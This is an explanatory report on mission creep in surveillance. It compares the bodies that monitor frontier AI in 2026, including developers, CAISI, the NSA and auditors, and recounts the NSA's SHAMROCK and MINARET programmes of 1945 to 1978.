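# Mission creep in AI monitoring: tools built to watch foreign adversaries, their use at home, and who should monitor frontier AI

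## What mission creep is, and what monitoring of frontier AI consists of

Mission creep is the gradual extension of a tool, a dataset or a legal power to purposes other than the one that justified it. Writers on technology and privacy often call it function creep. In many surveillance cases, a government builds a tool to watch foreign adversaries, and some years later officials use it on people at home.

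The problem has come up again because governments and companies are now building ways to monitor frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One reason for this monitoring is that hostile states may steal the models or use them for hacking and propaganda. But the companies that train and offer the models (the developers) also have many customers in their own countries, and a tool that can monitor a chatbot's foreign users can usually monitor its domestic users too.

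### When a change of purpose counts as creep

*Mission Creep* (2025), a Military.com article, traces the military term "mission creep" to Somalia, where President George H. W. Bush sent troops in 1992 with the limited aim of protecting aid deliveries. Within months the forces were pursuing a warlord, Mohamed Farrah Aidid, and in 1993 they fought the Battle of Mogadishu. They pursued him under a broadened UN mandate, so even in this textbook case the soldiers were not simply exceeding their orders.

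Adam Siegel tried to sort such cases in a 1998 study, which The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* summarises. In "task accretion", troops take on extra tasks that the original goal turns out to need. In "mission shift", they take on tasks that enlarge the mission. In "mission transition", they slide towards new objectives that nobody has clearly stated. Siegel called an explicit decision to change the mission a "mission leap".

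That last distinction matters most for surveillance. *Function creep and privacy*, from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, defines function creep broadly, as any new function in a system meant for something else or any link between two systems with different functions. On that definition, nearly every useful database has undergone it. *The concept of function creep*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), defines it more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-handling system is properly meant to do. The change has to be one of kind and happen without people acknowledging it as a change that needs discussion. According to Koops, this separates creep from innovation.

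A recent change to U.S. law shows how surveillance can expand without mission creep. Agencies may collect "foreign intelligence", roughly information about foreign governments, organisations or persons, under looser rules than those for criminal evidence. In April 2024 Congress added the international trade in fentanyl-type drugs and cocaine to the legal definition. A year later the court that supervises this surveillance approved collection on the subject, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The change may have been unwise, but legislators voted on it, judges reviewed it, and the government published it. It would have been mission creep if analysts had begun searching counter-terrorism data for drug dealers on their own, without an amendment.

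Identifying mission creep therefore means checking whether the use differs in kind from the stated purpose, and whether someone with the authority to change the purpose did so openly and beforehand. Legality alone does not settle whether a use is mission creep, because an agency's lawyers can reinterpret a statute in secret, and the new use may even survive in court, without anyone outside the agency having had the chance to object.

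Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, doubts that a system's "original purpose" is a firm enough baseline for judging mission creep. On this view, face recognition and similar systems are built for reuse, and treating each new use as an aberration makes the people who claim to control them look more in control than they are. The objection has some force, especially against vague mandates. If the stated purpose is "national security", hardly any use will count as a departure from it. European data protection law tries to supply a baseline through purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one without fresh justification. Kornweitz points out that security agencies' broad mandates often override this rule.

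The choice of operator can make people distrust a system before anyone has misused it. Kornweitz also describes a case in which the possibility of a new use did harm. The UN's World Food Programme, which held biometric data on people receiving aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared reprisals from the Assad government, although the programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

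### Why foreign and domestic surveillance have separate rules

States commonly give their spies more freedom abroad than at home, for several reasons. Foreign armies do not answer warrants and their officers rarely stand trial, so intelligence agencies need information about them more than evidence for court. People at home are subject to the police, courts and tax office of the state that is watching them, and they have constitutional rights against it. They can also vote the government out, and a government free to spy on its opponents could use what it learns to stay in power.

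In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) sets much of the boundary between foreign and domestic surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. It lapsed on June 12, 2026, though existing court approvals remained in effect. Under FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, information about a U.S. person must be *necessary* to American defence or security, while information about a foreigner need only *relate* to it.

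A U.S. person is a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. The term also includes companies incorporated in the United States and associations with a substantial number of American members. A foreign student in Boston is not a U.S. person, but Section 702 did not allow agencies to target anyone inside the country.

Suppose the NSA, the U.S. agency that intercepts communications, targets a shipping broker in Dubai whom it expects to discuss arms sales, and the broker writes to an accountant in Ohio. The agency now holds the accountant's messages. This is called incidental collection, the gathering of a U.S. person's communications because that person was in touch with a foreign target. Incidental collection is not necessarily rare, and the intelligence agencies concede in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a public booklet, that they have not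 been able to produce an accurate estimate of how much of it occurs.

If an analyst later searches the database for the accountant's email address, that is a U.S.-person query, meaning a search of foreign-intelligence data already collected, using a term that identifies a U.S. person. Minimization is the set of rules that limit what happens to the accountant's messages. The rules restrict access to trained staff, require deletion after a set period, and normally have reports say "named U.S. person #1" instead of giving the name.

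The agencies defend the query as harmless because it collects nothing new and can only find messages that a lawful target sent, received or possessed. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the practice, calls it a "backdoor search" because an agency can read an American's messages without ever having had to justify targeting that American. A federal court in New York took a similar view in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, treating the query as a search in its own right that presumptively needs a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The same argument could arise over an AI company's records, which also hold a great deal about Americans before any official queries them.

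The line between foreign and domestic surveillance was easier to hold when foreigners mostly used foreign telephones. Now a target in Dubai may well use an American email service, which is why Section 702 worked by compelling American companies to help. In 2024 Congress extended this requirement to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except hotels, dwellings, community facilities and restaurants. The wording seems to cover a data centre that rents out AI chips.

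AI services further blur the line between U.S. persons and foreigners. A developer incorporated in Delaware is a U.S. person, but its customers may be anywhere. Conversations with Americans and foreigners can be stored in the same logs, and a user's nationality is often a guess based on an email address, a payment card and an internet address that the user may have disguised. An American company may also run the account of a foreign client, or the reverse. Anyone applying a rule that covers only foreigners must first determine who is foreign.

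### AI that watches people, and tools that watch AI

"AI detection and monitoring tools" can mean AI that finds or classifies people. Hubbard's *Mission Creep* (2026), an article for the advocacy group American Immigration Council, describes Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that draws on more than 200 million images from U.S. government databases. Immigration officers have used such apps to check the citizenship of teenagers who carried no identification. Hubbard calls this mission creep, but checking citizenship inevitably means scanning some citizens, so the scans alone don't prove a new purpose. Hubbard's other example is stronger evidence of mission creep. The immigration agency ICE bought location-tracking and social-media tools whose makers advertise them for use at protests.

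Intelligence agencies use AI in this way too, although the evidence is thinner. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study centred on Britain, infers from leaks, procurement notices and public statements that agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets.

The phrase can also mean tools that detect what AI is doing. These tools vary a good deal in how much information they collect about people.

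Model testing examines a model's capabilities and safeguards without monitoring its users. CAISI is the AI-testing centre in the U.S. Commerce Department. Its parent agency, NIST, reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone can run it on their own machines. A tester can question such a model without seeing any customer records. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a set of test material meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry.

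Some tests gather data on people, such as uplift studies, which compare what participants achieve with and without a model's help. NIST released draft guidance on these studies for public comment with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). CAISI also has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop methods for keeping confidential data private in tests that need it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

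Use monitoring examines what people, or software agents acting for them, do with a model once it is available. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had caught a group using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state, closed its accounts and alerted victims and authorities. Use monitoring draws on highly personal data, including the text of conversations, uploaded files, account names, payment details and internet addresses. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Because a developer cannot know in advance which accounts belong to spies, its automatic checks also have to scan ordinary customers' traffic.

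Compute monitoring tracks who buys or rents the chips and data-centre capacity that large models need. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such monitoring involves collecting names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, but not the content of conversations. It also concerns far fewer people, since very few rent enough chips to train a frontier model. But a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so even a rule aimed only at foreigners gathers some information about citizens.

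Monitoring for AI-made propaganda means looking for covert campaigns that use AI to write posts, invent personas or produce images. An AI developer can search its own accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations originating in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Anyone else has to collect public posts, the links between accounts and the times of posting. Much of that material is political opinion, and an American who sincerely repeats a Russian slogan may look much like part of the operation to software that compares texts.

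Both meanings of "AI monitoring" apply to use monitoring and propaganda detection, because the tool that looks for misuse of AI is often an AI that sorts people. Model testing mostly avoids this overlap. A government does not have to give all of these jobs to one body, and they reveal different things about people, which is a reason to consider them separately.

### The agencies

Six American bodies recur in the history and in current proposals:

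- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also lets its director designate AI models with advanced cyber capabilities as "covered frontier models".
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a police force and the domestic counter-intelligence service, which puts it on both sides of the foreign-domestic line.
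- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs border control and immigration enforcement, the latter through ICE.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, helps civilian agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure defend their networks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is neither a police nor an intelligence body. By autumn 2026 the government was styling it CAISSI, with "SI" for "super intelligence". It is civilian but hardly disinterested, since NIST lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks.

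It is probably better to decide late who should do the monitoring, although arguments tend to start with this list and with whether the NSA or the Commerce Department should be in charge. Someone who must choose a monitor, or judge one already at work, first needs to know what the monitoring covers and whose data it reaches. They then need to know what happened when governments ran comparable tools, what the law allows each candidate to do at home, and how often the tool flags harmless people. Those answers make it possible to say who should run it and which limits on the operator an outsider could check.

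## Who monitors frontier AI now, and what data reaches the government

As of December 2026, AI developers do most of the monitoring of how people use frontier AI. The U.S. government's own programmes focus on testing what the models can do, usually before release, which doesn't require customer records. The government gets users' data mainly when a developer chooses to share it or is compelled to by a warrant or similar demand.

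### Developers and their users

Everything users type or upload passes through the developer's servers, so nobody has a fuller view of what they submit than the developer. Its software scans the traffic for signs of prohibited use, employees look into the accounts it flags, and the company can then close them.

Some of this work becomes public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a group that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. The accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing internal work reports, which revealed how the group thought about its own security. Investigators could hardly have learned this without reading the users' prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes banning Russian accounts that promoted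 the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts based in Israel. In October the company reported on further Russian and Iranian operations. Because these reports cover successful cases, they give little idea of how many harmless accounts staff reviewed to find them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile groups seldom stay on one platform and may use several companies' models at different stages of an operation. Developers therefore have good reason to share information about suspicious accounts, though each exchange also spreads the records of any innocent user whom the software flagged by mistake. They can also share information with governments, as Anthropic did when it alerted the authorities on its own initiative after catching the Chinese hacking group in 2025.

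### When a developer calls the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations that described gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. Staff banned the account and considered going to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), but decided against it. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which the company thought the conversations did not meet. OpenAI also defended a high threshold in general, arguing that a police visit can itself distress an account holder.

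She opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police had published her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The provincial government complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the account at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting.

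Federal ministers met OpenAI's managers and called the meeting "disappointing", but did not open an inquiry at that point (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, 2026). By February 26 OpenAI had changed its rules. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said it would now refer an account like the one it banned in June 2025. The company also promised further steps to meet the ministers' concerns, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

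Developers must decide whether to refer a user to the police without the hindsight that makes this referral look obvious. Presumably far more people describe gun violence to a chatbot for a story, for a game or out of anger than go on to shoot anyone. A lower threshold sends more of them to the police, though one case cannot show how many. False alarms also attract less attention than missed warnings, so public pressure on developers will tend to push the threshold down.

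The episode gave Canadian police a new source of leads without any new law. It doesn't meet Koops's definition of function creep, which requires the change to be unacknowledged, because OpenAI announced it. Still, the users whose conversations the company scans had no say in the change, and the company can move the threshold again at any time.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

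CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre was to keep testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

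Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, partly because its public reports had exposed security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. The halt cannot have covered everything for long, because NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies came out under the "super intelligence" label that the government adopted at the end of September. But that guidance covers methods rather than results. Without published results, outsiders can do little to check which models CAISI tests, for what, and on whose behalf.

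### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order that prompted the halt, Executive Order 14409, brought the NSA into the testing of commercial AI. Its text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, working with other agencies, build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
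2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
3. A developer that joins a voluntary framework can ask whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Government and developer choose those partners together.

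The order also bars treating any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump rejected hours before a planned signing.

The order covers access to models and gives no agency access to users' conversations, account details or payment records. The part that comes closest to affecting users is a separate section that tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI. That could well lead prosecutors to ask developers for more records, but they would have to use their existing legal powers.

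The program is less voluntary for developers than it looks, at least when it comes to the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Lawyers at Ropes & Gray add that companies may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure to join.

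According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. The order itself is less clear, because it assigns the benchmark to several agencies but leaves "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. The federation's proposal would be sensible on either reading. It wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

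The agencies finished the framework in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish it. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework, which was still secret a day later.

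Outsiders know the terms only from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers, but not open-weight ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who opens it. Those logs would contain information about the staff who handle the model, not its eventual customers.

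The NSA's main business is foreign communications, but in practice it will assess mostly American models. The assessments leave out open-weight models, such as those from China's DeepSeek and Z.ai, and a Chinese company with a closed model is unlikely to submit it to a U.S. intelligence agency. The American companies are U.S. persons in law, but the assessments are not surveillance of them because they hand over their models by agreement. The NSA is, however, building working relations with the firms that hold Americans' conversations.

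### The NSA as a customer

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August, "We want access to all the models," and said the agency meant to use that access. "Access" could mean using a model through a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not say which he meant or which companies were taking part.

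The remark therefore shows that the NSA both assesses the models and is eager to buy them, not that it wants developers' user logs. The NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to test the defences of U.S. military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. It does so despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The military is a larger customer, with agreements to run eight companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

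Kosiba promised that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, and Defense One's account specifically mentions surveillance law. This suggests that the NSA expects to apply the models to data covered by that law, such as intercepted messages. If so, the agency that assesses AI would also use it to sort communications, including some of Americans' communications collected incidentally.

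### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on September 29. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, for which later official statements name SpaceX. The two-page text calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

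- internal controls that track a model's abilities and behaviour in training and after release;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

The text had no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on them on December 3. Each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

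The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argues that outside audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law comparable to those of government oversight, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). He may be right that directors take such reports seriously, but securities law protects investors, and a company could mishandle its users' conversations for a long time before that became material to the share price.

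The controls apply to models rather than customers. But a company that checks how a released model behaves will probably have to look at its logs, and many of those record its answers to users. Any auditor who inspects the logs would see those conversations too. None of the reported terms provides for sending them to the government. However, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so an intelligence official now oversees the companies' pledges, much as the NSA's director decides on the covered models. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, has also kept a role. Curi reported in October that it ran the existing voluntary reviews, which by then covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

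### California's reports and the cloud companies' customers

California has a binding law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a developer losing control of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The law does not require developers to report individual users, and a case like Tumbler Ridge would not obviously fall under it. The emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government.

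In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent computing power and to report foreign customers' large AI training runs. The identity checks rest on an order that Trump signed at the end of his first term. The reporting requirement came from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. By late 2025, the department had not issued a final rule, and regular reports on foreign AI customers had not begun. Cloud companies do keep customer records for billing and security, and they hand them over when the law compels it.

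### AI as critical infrastructure

A proposal from the summer of 2026 could change what reaches the government more than the June order did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the September letter, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a status that dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals already have, with CISA as lead agency. Supporters argue that almost every other sector now depends on AI, so the effects of an attack on a model or data centre could spread to all of them. Designation would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources, according to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

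*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article in *The American Prospect*, argues that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information on U.S. citizens. Its anonymous sources expect the designation to be used mainly for surveillance of AI's critics, a prediction about motives that nobody can check. The article attributes the push for the designation to "AI industry groups", but the group whose report it cites had also pressed the White House to open its testing framework to the public.

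The worry still has some basis. Such a designation exists largely to help exchange information about threats, and "threat" can be interpreted broadly. A company could use the channel as intended, to report an attempted break-in at a data centre, but it could also send the names of people planning a lawful protest outside, who may never find out. This is less far-fetched given that in September the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, even at public demonstrations, might have to register with the government, according to Klippenstein's *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (2026). Security help for data centres does not require critics' names, so a designation could exclude them in writing. As of late November the designation was still only a proposal.

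### The operators compared

| Operator | What it sees | Legal basis | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Users: conversations, files, accounts, payments | Terms of service; disclosure law for emergencies and legal demands | Company staff; the public, through threat reports; police and other authorities in some cases |
| CAISI | Models, including unreleased ones and versions with reduced safeguards | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Other agencies and the developers; the public only in part since June 2026 |
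| NSA, with CISA, the Treasury and others | Closed models with strong hacking abilities; no users' conversations | Executive Order 14409; developers' access is voluntary | Agencies with clearance; developers "as appropriate" |
| Auditors and board committees | Companies' controls on their models, possibly with some user logs | White House Accord, a voluntary pledge | Company boards; the task force follows compliance |
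| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of serious incidents involving models | SB 53, binding on the largest developers | State officials; the federal government at the office's discretion |
| Cloud companies | Compute: customers' names, payments and usage | Contracts; the 2024 federal identity-check rule was only a proposal | The companies; government on legal demand |
| CISA, if AI becomes critical infrastructure | Threat information from developers and data centres; its reach over people is unsettled | None yet | Probably other agencies and companies in the sector |

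## Telegrams, watch lists and army files: the U.S. cases of 1945 to 1978

The public learned of most American domestic surveillance in this period from three inquiries in the 1970s. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights held hearings on the Army in 1971. A presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller reported on the CIA in June 1975. The Senate set up the Church Committee, under Frank Church of Idaho, in January 1975 to look for illegal, improper or unethical conduct in the intelligence work of any federal agency. The committee published its findings in April 1976. Together, the inquiries covered four programmes that began with a foreign or military purpose and later gathered information on Americans, many of them protesters.

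### SHAMROCK: international telegrams

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. When the fighting stopped in August 1945, the Army wanted to keep receiving those of foreign governments, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies that carried most of the traffic to cooperate. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes what happened. ITT refused, but Western Union agreed unless the attorney general ruled the scheme illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing, and its president agreed on a similar condition. RCA was taking part by October, although the companies' lawyers had all advised against the scheme.

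The companies kept asking for protection. In December 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office asked Congress to change the law so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. A Senate committee approved the amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department decided against a debate on the Senate floor. The amendment would have authorised the programme as the Army first conceived it. Without it, the companies kept handing over telegrams for another 27 years, relying on spoken assurances, the last given in 1949.

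For most of its first two decades, SHAMROCK affected Americans mostly incidentally. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international messages, but government staff sorted them by hand for foreign traffic, and there were probably too many to search by content. The NSA inherited the programme when President Truman created the agency in 1952. In 1963 RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, an ordinary upgrade to its record-keeping that allowed the NSA to sort them by computer against its selection criteria by 1964. ITT made the same change at about the same time. Because the criteria included lists of names from other agencies, the NSA could now pick out the telegrams of particular Americans without asking the companies for anything new.

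The companies never asked what the NSA did with the telegrams, and the NSA never told them. In February 1968 a vice president of Western Union International found a microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. The NSA courier who collected the film said he did not know the basis for the arrangement. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that to the best of his knowledge no president after Truman had known of the programme. He also recalled a 1970 discussion about letting the FBI take over the programme to learn more about unrest at home. The FBI did not want the responsibility, and the NSA did not want to endanger its relations with the companies.

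The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. The committee thought it was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, ended it on May 15, 1975. The NSA said this was because the telegrams had lost their intelligence value and the risk of exposure had grown. That month the committee had received documents from the Rockefeller inquiry that alluded to the operation, and newspapers published parts of the story that summer. Church read the committee's account into the public record in November, over the NSA's objections.

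L. Britt Snider, one of the two staff members who worked on the NSA inquiry, writes in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that people regarded the NSA as the most secretive of the agencies. The NSA assured the committee that staff had examined every relevant document, but in March 1976, as the findings were about to go to press, it reported that a lower-level employee had been keeping another file.

### MINARET: how the NSA's watch lists worked

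A watch list was a list of words, phrases and names that the NSA used to pick useful messages out of intercepted traffic. Most of the names were always foreign. In the early 1960s the FBI sent the NSA the names of some Americans who had dealings with Cuba. The Secret Service sent the names of the president and others it protected, so that the NSA could spot threats to them. Requests were infrequent, and the NSA had no regular programme for listing Americans.

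On October 20, 1967, after riots and large antiwar protests, General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked the NSA for continuing information on whether foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. He also wanted to know which Americans were in contact with foreign agents. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. The NSA's director agreed the next day and notified the United States Intelligence Board, the interagency body that set the NSA's tasks. The board never discussed or approved putting Americans on the watch lists.

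Agencies sent names for the watch lists straight to the NSA, and until 1969 they sometimes did so by telephone or in person. They submitted about 1,200 American names between 1967 and 1973. The FBI supplied about 950 and the Secret Service about 180, with smaller numbers from the CIA, the military services and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The NSA added between 50 and 75 of its own. It generally let the requesting agency judge whether a request was lawful. At their peak in early 1973, the lists held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones.

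The grounds for listing someone widened over time. The Secret Service went from listing people who might threaten the president to listing people who might attend a march, arguing that demonstrations could endanger the officials it guarded. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told the NSA in 1970 that white and black "racial extremists" were natural allies of the country's foreign enemies. By that reasoning, a foreign-intelligence agency could take an interest in a domestic group even if no one had found the group in contact with a foreigner.

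The NSA intercepted everything on certain communications links with at least one end abroad, then searched the traffic for the terms on its watch lists. A person's name could bring up any message to, from or about that person, and an organisation's name could bring up the messages of all its members. NSA staff widened the search by adding aliases, addresses and the names of an organisation's officers.

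So the surveillance also caught many people who were not on the lists. Analysts selected a message that mentioned a senator's wife, a dispatch that a journalist in Southeast Asia had sent to his New York magazine, messages about a concert for peace, and invitations that a supporter of the war had sent to speakers for a rally. The encyclopaedia article *Church Committee* cites a declassified NSA history that names Frank Church, Howard Baker and Walter Mondale, three senators who later sat on the committee, among the people the agency had indexed.

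The NSA normally gave each intelligence report a serial number and filed it. From 1967 it disguised its reports of messages between two Americans. It marked them Top Secret and "For Background Use Only", left out the serial number and any mention of the NSA, and kept them out of the regular files. In July 1969 a formal charter named the programme MINARET and extended this treatment to every message to, from or mentioning a U.S. citizen. Recipients could not use these reports in official studies, and the NSA asked some recipients to return or destroy them within two weeks.

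NSA officials told the committee that they were protecting their sources and the privacy of the Americans concerned. Protecting sources cannot be the whole explanation, because the NSA did not apply the two-week rule even to its most sensitive foreign reports. The committee concluded that the agency was also hiding its part in work outside its regular mission. The charter described restricting knowledge of the NSA's role as an "equally important aspect" of the project.

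The charter also broadened the purpose of the lists. Yarborough had asked about foreign control less than two years earlier, but the charter covered both foreigners who tried to influence American groups and Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign connection. An assistant director of the NSA issued the charter, and the agencies that used the lists learned of the new procedures only after the NSA had adopted them.

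**The drug list.** In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, a forerunner of the Drug Enforcement Administration, suspected that dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in New York. The bureau believed it could not legally tap the phones, so it asked the NSA to listen to the international circuits that carried the calls. These circuits gave the NSA access to calls between South America and cities across the United States. The bureau submitted a list of 450 American names, which led to about 1,900 reports.

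The NSA considered the American names too sensitive for the young soldiers who staffed its listening post, so in late 1972 it asked the CIA to provide career operators. The Rockefeller inquiry found no evidence that the CIA had targeted citizens in this work. The Church Committee rejected that finding after reading an internal CIA memorandum, which recorded that the NSA had supplied the "sensitive" names.

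In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Keith* that the government needed a warrant to wiretap Americans in the name of domestic security. It did not decide what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. In January 1973 the CIA's general counsel concluded that the drug intercepts served law enforcement, a role the CIA's charter forbids, and the CIA withdrew. The NSA, which had no statutory charter, continued until June, when it also dropped the drug list.

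The Justice Department then learned of the main list through a criminal prosecution. The defendants included members of a group on the list, and the NSA had passed some of their international messages to the FBI and the Secret Service. The government dropped the case rather than explain the programme in court. Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen, who had not known about the lists, asked the FBI how the lists fitted with *Keith*. The FBI's new director, Clarence Kelley, answered that the NSA had not conducted electronic surveillance of these people, because under its procedures it did not know whose messages it might gather. The committee found this hard to defend, since the FBI had supplied the names.

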